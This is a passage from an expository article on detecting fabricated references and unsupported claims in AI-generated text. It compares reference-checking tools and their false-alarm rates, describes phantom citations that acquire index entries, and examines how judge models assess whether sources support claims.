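Outsiders can check a reference without access to the model that wrote it, by searching publication indexes and library catalogues. The question is unusually clear, because a paper called "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" either appeared in the journal that ChatGPT named or did not. Alkaissi and McFarlane looked up five such references by hand. Several free programs now check whole reference lists, but when two researchers compared five of these programs in 2026, each one wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references.

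### From reference list to verdict

HalluCiteChecker (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) is a simple example that runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. It first extracts the reference list from a PDF and splits it into separate references. It then labels the parts of each reference, such as the title, authors and journal. Finally, it searches for the title in three databases: the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics), DBLP (computer science) and arXiv (preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for a journal).

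Titles often fail to match character for character, so the program needs a measure of similarity and a threshold. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives a common formula:

similarity = 1 − d/L

HalluCiteChecker accepts two titles as a match if their similarity, 1 − d/L, is at least 0.9. Here L is the length of the longer title, and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn one title into the other. "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" has 32 characters, so a version with three wrong characters would pass (0.91) and one with four would fail (0.88).

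Sakai and colleagues search by title because the names of authors and journals often appear in shortened forms and many references have no DOI. Abbonato's program, CheckIfExist, also compares authors, journal and year. It starts with Crossref, an index of more than 140 million works with DOIs. If Crossref has no good match or the details conflict, the program searches two other large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.

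### How real references get lost

Each step can make a real work look fabricated. A PDF stores where words sit on a page, so a program has to guess where one reference ends and the next begins. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, and the paper's supplement compares three extraction methods on the same 2,201 papers. The methods found between 107,241 and 112,353 references. For any two methods, only 85% to 94% of the references found by either were found by both.

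Parsing adds more errors. Zhao and colleagues' first search failed to match 4.9% of references. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%. The model then corrected titles that the parser had misread, for example by taking the journal's name for the title, and a second search cut the figure to 1.54%. So roughly two-thirds of the initial failures were due to non-academic sources or misread titles rather than missing works. The team also excluded 18.2% of references because they gave no title, as is normal in some fields.

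Even a correctly parsed reference may be missing from the index. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Works that exist only in print, including many older books, may not be in any online index. Zhao and colleagues also found papers from non-English journals among their unmatched references, some under a translated title and some under the original one. To deal with this in medical papers, they excluded every journal that had appeared in references fewer than ten times before 2023. This prevents false alarms, but it also excludes any fabricated reference to an invented journal.

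The matching rule can reject real references and accept invented ones. If a reference to Alkaissi and McFarlane's editorial, "Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT: Implications in Scientific Writing", gives only the part before the colon, the title has 36 characters instead of 72, so its similarity is only 0.5. Zhao and colleagues accept a shortened title if it has at least ten letters or digits and the longer title begins or ends with it. But if an index contained a book called "Bone Metabolism", their rule would also accept ChatGPT's invented "Homocysteine and bone metabolism".

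### Real titles with the wrong details

Many fabricated references combine real parts. Nature (2026) reported on one with a title similar to that of a 2021 preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, although Cabanac had never formally published the work, and the DOI it gave did not lead to the preprint. Someone who searched only for the title might find the preprint and accept the reference as real.

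Comparing the authors helps with such cases. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, took 100 fabricated references that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They ran them through a checker on the website AtomGPT, which finds the closest real paper and calculates

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal,

where each part measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more counts as verified, 60 to 79 as partly supported, and anything lower as probably hallucinated. If the program finds no authors or no journal in the reference, it uses the title's score in their place. A reference with a real title, entirely wrong authors and no journal therefore scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, just low enough to keep it from passing.

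The checker rated 66 of the 100 references as probably hallucinated, 28 as partly supported and 6 as verified. Its recall is therefore 66%, or 94% if the user looks into every partly supported reference. All six wrongly verified references had titles almost identical to a real paper's. In two of them the checker had found no authors, so the title's high score counted for the authors too.

Neralla and colleagues' figures suggest that a check based on titles alone would reject most of these references, although they conclude the opposite. The 66 references in the lowest group had an average title score of only 46. The check would probably have passed most of the 28 partial matches, whose titles averaged 94.

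The recall figures may be too high, because GPTZero's own automatic checker had flagged all 100 references before people confirmed them. The set would therefore leave out fabricated references that such programs tend to miss. It also contains no correct references, so it cannot show how often the checker raises false alarms.

A program that flags every wrong detail in a reference will flag many real works, because people also make mistakes in references. Abbonato cites studies, published long before ChatGPT, in which 25% to 54% of references had at least one error.

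### Five tools on the same references

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) measured false alarms by running five free tools on three scholarly documents with 104 references. Badalova and Mayr had checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
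|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references but missed 15 problems. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags were no more useful than picking references at random. Its developer designed it for papers formatted for one group of conferences, which may explain the result.

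Searching more databases did not prevent false alarms. Hallucinator searches at least nine sources and wrongly flagged 28 references, while HalluCiteChecker searches three and wrongly flagged 20. HalluCiteChecker likely raised fewer false alarms because it compares only titles, while the other tools also compare details such as authors.

The test is small, and Badalova and Mayr chose documents they knew contained hallucinated references. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problems. The problems include wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and inconsistent publication details, so the recall figures cover more than fabricated references. With only 71 sound references, RefChecker's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 62%, even if the three documents are typical.

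General chatbots can carry out the same lookups. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, took 100 references from student dissertations, planted faults in 20 of them, and had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 check them all. Ten of the faulty references were to works that did not exist. Claude flagged all ten and Gemini flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. Ten references are too few to establish what share of fabricated references either chatbot catches, since a checker that catches only three-quarters of them would still catch all ten about one time in eighteen. Ali and Elawady do not report how many of the 80 sound references the chatbots flagged.

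### When fabricated references are rare

Almost a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test had problems. Fabricated references are far rarer in ordinary papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that they made up 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 references would include 39 fabricated ones and 9,961 real ones. A program with RefChecker's error rates would catch about 38 of the fabricated references (32/33 × 39) and wrongly flag about 5,050 of the real ones (36/71 × 9,961). Only about 38 of the 5,088 flagged references would be fabricated, a precision of 0.7%. None of the other four tools would reach 1% precision.

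A pass is more informative than a flag, because only about one of the roughly 4,910 references that pass would be fabricated. A journal could therefore use the program to halve the number of references its staff look up, but a flag alone would not justify accusing an author.

For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false-positive rate f would have to satisfy

38 / (38 + 9,961 × f) = 0.9,

which gives about 0.04%, or four false alarms in 10,000 sound references. RefChecker's rate in the test was about 1,200 times higher.

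Cleaner input and a narrower question would close part of this gap. Zhao and colleagues' title search left 1.54% of references unmatched, or 154 in 10,000, before a final lookup in Google Scholar. If those 154 included all 39 fabricated references, precision would be about 25%. This comparison is rough because the 1.54% covers four collections of papers over several years.

RefChecker's flags would be more reliable on references taken straight from a chatbot. At the 7% fabrication rate reported in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, about 13% of the references RefChecker flagged would be fabricated. Someone who gets 20 references from a chatbot may do better to look up all 20.

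### Checks that use no database

Other checks look for signs of fabrication without consulting an index, such as whether only one model cites a title. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized models, without web search, for references in four fields and compared the resulting 69,557 citations with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Naser confirmed 16.5% of the titles cited by only one model, 87.4% of those cited by two and 95.6% of those cited by three or more.

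Asking the same model three times gave a similar result. The databases confirmed 28.6% of the citations that appeared in only one answer and 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. Like SelfCheckGPT, this method relies on invented content varying from one answer to the next.

Naser calls the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% a 5.8-fold improvement, but 16.5% is the rate for the least reliable group of citations. The databases confirmed 58% of all citations, so the improvement from agreement is much smaller when compared with the average citation.

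The design may also have inflated the agreement. In some prompts, Naser gave the models a list of papers to choose from. The hallucination rates were 55% and 74% for the prompts that made models cite from memory, but 42% overall, so the overall figure probably includes citations from the supplied lists. Models that choose from the same list will often pick the same real papers, regardless of what they could cite from memory.

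The threshold also has a large effect on the measured hallucination rate. Naser scores each match from 0 to 100 and counts everything below 80 as hallucinated. But GPT-4.1-mini, using web search, classified 71 of 75 citations with scores from 65 to 79 as real. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%, so more than half of the "hallucinated" citations were probably real works with faulty details.

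Agreement between models is still an easy way to find references that are likely to be real, but it favours famous papers. For each model, the cited papers that were confirmed to exist had a median of at least 359 citations, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100. A user who kept only the works that several models named would probably discard many real but less well-known ones.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Its 27 features include the title length, the number of authors and the year. Of the references labelled as hallucinated, 5% contain "et al.", for example, compared with 22% of the confirmed ones. On references from models left out of its training, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.834, ranging from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini.

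Because so many of the references labelled as hallucinated were probably real, part of this score may come from recognising careless details rather than invented works. The classifier could help an editor decide which references to look up first. It cannot confirm that a reference exists, and it would lose some of its clues if a journal's style fixed the number of authors listed.

### Indexes that list works nobody wrote

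A lookup works because an index normally has an entry for a real work and none for an invented one, but repeated citation can give an invented work an entry too. In December 2025, the education researcher and journal editor Ben Williamson received a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article attributed to him that he had never written. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reproduces a post in which Williamson describes finding the same title elsewhere with a different year, a different journal and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva.

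*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Tay, examines a nonexistent article that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Tay explains that when Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it can create an entry from other papers' reference lists alone. This helps with real works that are not online, but it also gives fabricated works entries and citation counts.

Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant) to find the article. It replied that the article existed and pointed to another journal's web page, which only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the fake, but its answers changed with the prompt. RefChecker has a language model search the web when a reference looks suspicious, so it could also mistake a citation of a fake article for evidence that the article exists.

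The nonexistent reference may have started as a person's mistake. Tay found papers citing it that were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and suggests that an author may have confused two real works or copied a faulty reference. However, the papers came from poor sources, so their dates may be wrong.

Çıtak (2025) reports that Andrew Heiss, who studies public policy at Georgia State University, found dozens of published articles citing variants of nonexistent works. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues describe unverifiable works that appeared in Google Scholar after other papers had cited them.

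Zhao and colleagues looked for references that Google Scholar listed only because other papers cited them. The share of such references rose steeply from mid-2024 in all four collections they studied. Some are real works that no index covers, but these are unlikely to explain such a sudden rise. The team required at least three citations or mentions before treating a reference as real, so that a single paper citing a fake would not be enough. Williamson's phantom article would still pass that test, because it has 43 citations.

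Models may also invent the same reference more than once. In a 2026 study based on 137 papers, Spennemann traced versions of the phantom article and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models*, Digital Humanities Now's summary of the study, describes the versions as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Spennemann also examined ten AI-generated essays on the same subject and found that 9.2% of their references were fabricated. One exactly matched the most common version of the phantom article.

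The match shows that a model can repeat a fabricated reference already in circulation, but it does not show how. A model with web search may have found the reference in an existing paper, and a model without search may have combined the same likely names and keywords again. Some of the duplicates in the 137 papers may come from people who copied reference lists. Whatever the cause, a fabricated reference that several models produce would pass a check based on agreement among models.

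### Looking where the work should be

A checker can avoid most contamination by looking for the work itself and ignoring mentions of it. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to create entries for references they cannot match. But a loose matching rule may still link a phantom reference to a real paper with a similar title.

A reference to a journal article also says where the article should be. Williamson's phantom is supposed to be on pages 279–296 of volume 20, issue 3 of the *European Educational Research Journal*. A title's absence from a general index proves little, because no index covers everything. But an issue's contents page should list every article in it, so if the article is not there, the reference is wrong, no matter how many papers cite it. Walters and Wilder's search included this step. It takes longer than a database query and does not work for books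 or reports, which have no issue to check.

Developers can also build the check into the writing process. Tay describes research tools that search a fixed database and have the model cite each source by an identifier. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier belongs to a document the search returned, and fills in the authors and title from the database. The model never writes the reference itself, so it can almost never invent one. It can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not make.

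## Checking whether a source supports a claim

An answer can cite a real paper for something the paper does not contain. To catch this, a checker has to compare the claim with the paper's text. Most automatic checkers split an answer into atomic claims, find a source for each one, and have a language model, called a judge model, decide whether the source supports the claim.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used this procedure to compare chatbots' biographies of real people with Wikipedia. The next year, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which uses Google searches instead. The basic steps are the same in 2026, though the judge models are newer and the sources are often specialised. For example, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies them to medical answers, and *GANDR* (2026) to legal ones.

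The procedure can test for factual errors, using any reliable source, or for unsupported claims, using only the source the answer cites. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls the first test factuality and the second attribution.

### The procedure on a sample paragraph

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, in 2019. It requires only one dose and protects against every species of Ebola virus." The chatbot cites the FDA's approval announcement.

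The checker first splits the paragraph into atomic claims. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts.

Next, the checker restores context that the split removed. "It requires only one dose" can't be checked on its own, so the checker replaces "it" with "Ervebo".

The checker then downloads the FDA's announcement to test the citation. If it were testing whether the claims are true, it would search the web or a trusted collection of documents. If a document is long, the checker usually selects the passages that best match the claim.

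The judge model receives each claim with the evidence and a question such as "True or False?" Its verdicts might look like this:

| Atomic claim | Content of the announcement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved Ervebo. | Reports the approval | Supported |
| Ervebo was the first Ebola vaccine with FDA approval. | Calls it the first | Supported |
| The FDA approved Ervebo in 2019. | Dated December 2019 | Supported |
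| Ervebo requires only one dose. | Describes a single-dose injection | Supported |
| Ervebo protects against every species of Ebola virus. | Mentions only the Zaire species | Not supported |

Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. The FActScore of an answer is the share of its claims that are supported, here 4/5, or 80%. A stricter rule would fail the whole answer because one claim lacks support.

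The checker also needs a rule for which claims a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This often matches what the writer meant, but it can also check a source against claims the writer didn't attribute to it. *ReportBench* (2025) instructs a model to pair a statement with each of its links separately. If a sentence takes a date from one page and a dose from another, neither page supports the whole sentence, even though the two together do.

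The choice of source also affects the result. *FactAlign* (2024) repeated SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google. The correlation between its counts and SAFE's was 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones.

### How errors compound

Suppose splitting, retrieval and judging each succeed 95% of the time, independently. The checker handles 0.95³, or about 86%, of claims correctly. In an answer with twenty claims, it gets all of them right about 5% of the time and mishandles about three on average. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the checker would handle 97% of claims correctly, and all twenty about 55% of the time.

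These figures are approximate because some errors cancel out. If retrieval fails for a false claim, the judge model finds no support and gives the right verdict by accident. Errors also tend to cluster. If one page fails to load, the checker cannot test any of the claims that depend on it.

When unsupported statements cluster in some answers, the share of answers that are fully supported can be much higher than if those statements were scattered at random. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that when GPT-4 answered medical questions with web search, its sources supported 69% of its statements. With about six statements per answer, random scattering would leave only about 10% of answers fully supported. The actual figure was 54%, partly because more than a fifth of the answers cited no source at all, so all the statements in them were unsupported.

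Splitting answers into statements can be quite accurate. In the same study, a doctor compared 330 statements that GPT-4 had extracted with the 72 answers they came from. GPT-4 had added nothing and had missed six statements, about 2%. Many evaluations don't test this step. For example, the annotators who tested GANDR's checker worked from the checker's own list of claims, so they could not notice any that it had dropped.

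Splitting can also lose the connection between two claims, such as ChatGPT's false link between homocysteine and vitamin K.

Retrieval can fail even when people do it. Min and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this in its article on the newspaper but not in the one on Arbore.

### Audits of cited answers

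*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) used its checker, SourceCheckup, to test seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. The checker compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers had at least one.

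SourceCheckup compares each statement in an answer with every source cited in that answer, and counts the statement as supported if any of them backs it. This is lenient, because a statement can pass even if the link beside it leads to the wrong page. Wu and colleagues measured support instead of truth, partly because doctors can disagree about whether a medical claim is correct.

Later audits covered web search more broadly, including "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents and AI search engines from several companies. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write reports on research questions. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums and evaluated 761,495 citations.

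| Audit | Unit that passes | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search | A statement that any source in the answer supports | About 70% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | A citation that supports its statement | 40–80%, depending on the system |
| Onweller and colleagues | A claim that its cited page supports | 24–77%, depending on the model |
| Seo and colleagues | A citing sentence that scores at least 3 out of 5 for fidelity to its source | 55–88%, depending on the model |

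The audits use different questions, models and rules, so the table does not show a trend. In all of them, unsupported claims are common even when the links work. None covers today's leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so current rates may be lower.

For the eleven leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of cited links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% of GPT-5 Mini's claims, 48% of GPT-5.4's and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's, which was the best result. A working link to a relevant page is therefore little evidence that the page supports the claim.

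These support rates may be somewhat too low. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as a failure if the judge model was uncertain, and their citation rule can attach a source to sentences it was never meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much higher rates from the DeepResearch Bench benchmark, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, but the systems and scoring rules differed.

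Onweller and colleagues also found that sources supported a smaller share of models' claims when the models searched more. Sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it was allowed two tool calls, but only 17% when it was allowed 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. They suggest that models confuse facts when they combine many sources. The size of the drop is uncertain because the percentages at two calls could come from very few claims (79% could be 11 of 14, and 80% could be 4 of 5). Longer reports may also contain more uncited sentences, which the citation rule can assign to the wrong source.

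Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a more recent medical study, in which Shin and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 cardiology reviews. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. These figures do not mainly measure whether the references support the reviews' claims, though the study has sometimes been taken as evidence of that.

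In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed number led to a different article, although Yesil Science presents these errors as real papers cited for claims they never made. Correcting the number would fix such a reference but would not show whether the intended article supports the claim. The team also tested an automatic check on 270 references that experts had reviewed. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. This is an impressive result for checking references, but it does not measure how accurately the check can tell whether a source supports a claim.

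### How well judge models agree with experts

All of these audits rely on judge models, so their results depend on how accurate the judges are. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) did this for reports on computer science, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) did it for clinical claims that models backed with word-for-word quotes.

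| Test | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' 2024 study | Whether a web page supports a medical statement | 88% with the majority of three doctors |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Whether a quote supports a clinical claim fully, partly or not at all | 91% with one annotator, 89% with another |
| Hwang and colleagues | Whether a claim's citations fully support it | 69% |
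| Hwang and colleagues | Whether a citation supports its claim at least partly | 75% |
| *GANDR* | Which of four verdicts applies to a legal claim | 46% |

Part of the variation comes from the difficulty of the task. A judge that only reads a short quote cannot overlook the relevant passage, and four possible verdicts leave more room for disagreement than two. GANDR's judge and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked adequate support, but not on the reason. Of the 35 claims that the judge labelled "miscited" and on which the annotators agreed with each other, the annotators labelled only 15 "miscited".

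Wu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict more often than the doctors agreed with one another (88% versus 85%). This comparison favours GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more stable than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors between 81% and 88% of the time, averaging about 85%, which is about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. However, the doctors were asked whether GPT-4's verdicts were correct, so seeing those verdicts may have influenced them. GANDR's annotators could not see the judge's verdicts.

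The overall rate of agreement also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes. Wu and colleagues had doctors review 110 statements that GPT-4 had flagged as unsupported, and the doctors agreed on 105 of them. GPT-4's precision was therefore about 95%, but its recall can't be calculated from this test, which did not include statements that GPT-4 had judged to be supported.

Judge models can be too lenient or too strict. Hwang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was usually more lenient than the experts. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a DeepSeek judge was stricter than the annotators in all 14 disagreements. Users therefore need to test a judge on the kind of claim they want it to check, as with detectors that look inside a model.

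Judges can also mistake a shared topic for support. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations so that they pointed to the wrong page of a genuine case. When the models missed the change, they accepted the citation because the case was on the right subject. When told to check the cited page itself, they caught more of the altered citations but also raised more false alarms.

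An automatic checker can produce an accurate average score while misjudging many individual claims. Min and colleagues report an "error rate" below 2% for their checker, but this is the difference between its average score and the human one. People found support for 42.5% of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The paper's random-guessing baseline marks 50% of facts as supported, so its "error rate" is only 7.5%, although half of its verdicts are wrong.

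### Errors that the judge and the writer share

A judge model may have learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking. Min and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to judge biographies written by three systems, first without evidence and then with passages from Wikipedia. Their results suggest that shared falsehoods are a serious problem when the judge works from memory, and a much smaller one when it can read a source.

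| System that wrote the biographies | Supported, according to people | Accepted by ChatGPT from memory | Accepted by ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI, which used web search | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked facts from memory, it accepted 90% of those in biographies it had written, although people could find support for only 58%. It accepted fewer of PerplexityAI's facts, even though more of those were right. A general tendency to answer "true" cannot explain this difference, but shared errors could, since ChatGPT and InstructGPT are closely related and both wrote without looking anything up. When ChatGPT had Wikipedia passages to check against, it overestimated its own accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 32.

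A model that judges claims against their sources could still favour text that the same model wrote. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with doctors' on statements from two models. Agreement was 88% for statements by GPT-4 and 89% for statements by Claude 2.1, so they found no sign of favouritism. But with only 100 pairs of statement and source from Claude, the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. It also did not measure whether the model that wrote a statement and the model that judged it made the same errors in interpreting the source.

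### Where people disagree about support

People disagree about what counts as support, so even a perfect judge model could not agree with everyone. Min and colleagues split text into single facts partly to avoid the label "partly supported", which different people apply differently. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which system had written the biography. Biographies are an easy case because they contain mostly names, dates and events. Wu's three doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on medical statements, even though they had only two labels.

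Splitting text into separate claims removes one source of disagreement, but annotators may still disagree about how much a reader may infer from the source. For example, the FDA announced in 2019 that it had approved the vaccine Ervebo for people aged 18 and over. If a chatbot writes that the vaccine was not yet approved for children, one annotator may accept this as obvious, while another may reject it because the announcement does not mention children. A claim that Ervebo "works well in adults" is even harder to check, because annotators must also decide how much protection counts as working well.

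Expertise does not necessarily settle whether a source supports a claim. Hwang and colleagues compared expert and automatic rankings of reports by how fully the citations supported the claims. The rankings agreed in 63% of comparisons when the questions were near the experts' fields, but in only 53% when the experts had written the questions about subjects they knew intimately. They suggest that specialists expect more thorough support. The groups of questions were small (20 and 25), so the difference may be partly due to chance.

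FActScore assumes that nobody can dispute whether a source supports a fact. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version that uses openly available models, keeps this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a date of birth but not for many scientific claims, where support depends on a study's size, its methods and the group it covered.

### When the source is wrong or out of date

A claim can match its source and still be false. One of PerplexityAI's biographies said that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director. The text of a Wikipedia article said the same, but a table in that article correctly listed only one. Whether a checker caught the error would depend on whether it retrieved the text or the table. FActScore assumes that its sources do not contradict one another, so it has no rule for such cases.

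A source may also support a claim but be the wrong kind of source for the question. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. For example, a patient's blog can support a claim about a drug but not be a good reason to take the drug.

Seo and colleagues measured the suitability of sources separately and judged that 27% of citations came from unsuitable types of source. The models that represented their sources most faithfully did not choose the best sources. GPT-5 distorted 42% of its sources but chose an unsuitable type only 8% of the time, while Claude Haiku distorted 12% and chose an unsuitable type 30% of the time. An audit of support alone would rank Claude Haiku far ahead of GPT-5 without detecting that it chose unsuitable sources more often.

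Sources can also become outdated. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judge models detect that a newer document has replaced a cited one. Given the publisher's complete record of replacements, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. With some replacements deleted from the record, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than with the texts alone. They seem to have treated a missing entry as evidence that the document was still current. Warning them that the record might be incomplete mostly restored the performance of three of the four judges, but also brought back their false alarms.

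The same problem could arise with retracted papers. A paper's text does not change the moment a journal retracts it, and copies without a retraction notice may stay online. A judge model that reads only the text would find the same support as before. To catch the retraction, the checker would have to consult a separate list of retracted papers, and it could still miss the retraction if the list is incomplete.

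### When the source is missing or machine-written

Automatic checkers cannot open many of the pages that models cite. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of links because of paywalls or missing pages. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58% of theirs, partly because many forums block automated visitors. They argue that the failure rates they report are underestimates because forums are often unsuitable sources. This makes sense for the rate of unsuitable sources, but the effect on the rate of distortion is unclear because a model can summarise a forum post accurately.

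How an audit treats pages it cannot open can change its result considerably. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that between 3% and 13% of links are fabricated. Suppose 10% of an answer's links are fabricated and the working ones support 90% of their claims. An audit that leaves out dead links would report 90% support, but only 81% of all the cited claims are supported. Excluding paywalled pages is more reasonable because they may well support the claims, but those claims remain unchecked.

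A language model may have written the source. If the source contains a false claim and another model cites it, the checker will find that the source supports the claim. Finding the claim on several pages doesn't help much if it was copied from the same place each time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) warns that the output of research agents could also enter the data used to train and evaluate later systems, making both training and evaluation less reliable.

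*Beyond fabrication* (2026) checks the numbers in papers written by AI agents against the records of the experiments those agents ran. These records can contain thousands of results, and the same value may appear for several quantities. For example, a paper might report an accuracy of 0.91 for one method when the records give that figure for another. A checker that only searched for "0.91" would wrongly pass the claim.

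### Claims for which no source exists

Claims that something has not happened, or that nobody has reported it, are difficult to check. A single report can disprove such a claim, but a search that finds nothing cannot prove it, as Alkaissi and McFarlane acknowledged about their Pompe disease question. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the record searched is complete, such as the FDA's list of approved vaccines, but no comparable list covers everything doctors have observed.

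Checkers often infer that a claim is false because the source doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that seven were errors that became apparent only after reading a whole Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. One was a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charity. Wikipedia doesn't mention a donation, but that is weak evidence that he never made one.

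New findings pose a similar problem. Earlier papers cannot confirm them, so a checker that requires support from the literature will flag every one. The checker can still check the background claims and compare the reported numbers with the data or the experiment's records, as *Beyond fabrication* does. These checks can show that the paper reports the experiment accurately, but not that the experiment was sound or that another team would get the same result.

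Checking each claim also misses whatever the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Every fact in it could be supported, yet the reader would still get a misleading account of her life. *Autonomous Research Agents* identifies this as a weakness shared by FActScore, SAFE and the later method VeriScore.

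### Where comparison with sources works well

Many of the claims people ask chatbots about have good, accessible sources, and the procedure is much more useful for these. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to almost 80% of questions based on the Mayo Clinic's patient information pages, but to around 30% of questions from a Reddit medical forum. These percentages measure how well sources supported the model's answers, not the checker's accuracy, but they show that support depends heavily on whether a single clear source covers the question.

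Automatic checkers have also improved since 2023, when Min and colleagues built theirs with ChatGPT and a small LLaMA model. Current checkers can use far more capable models and retrieve newer pages. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that PaperQA2, a system that searches scientific papers, can match human experts at summarising literature and detecting contradictions. *HallucinationHunter* links each claim to a segment of the supplied sources and marks or removes unsupported claims, so a user can keep the rest of the answer.

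Better judges and retrieval reduce the errors that compound over a long answer. They cannot supply missing evidence or correct a false source, but most dates, doses and quotations can be checked against accurate sources that already exist. A checker can also make human review of these claims much faster by showing the relevant passage next to each one.

Asking for exact quotes simplifies the task further. Ordinary software can confirm that a quote appears in the source by comparing the characters. The judge model then only has to decide whether a sentence or two supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge agreed with people on this task about 90% of the time. A quote can still mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies it, so the checker should also show some of the surrounding text.

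## Where a check can carry a guarantee

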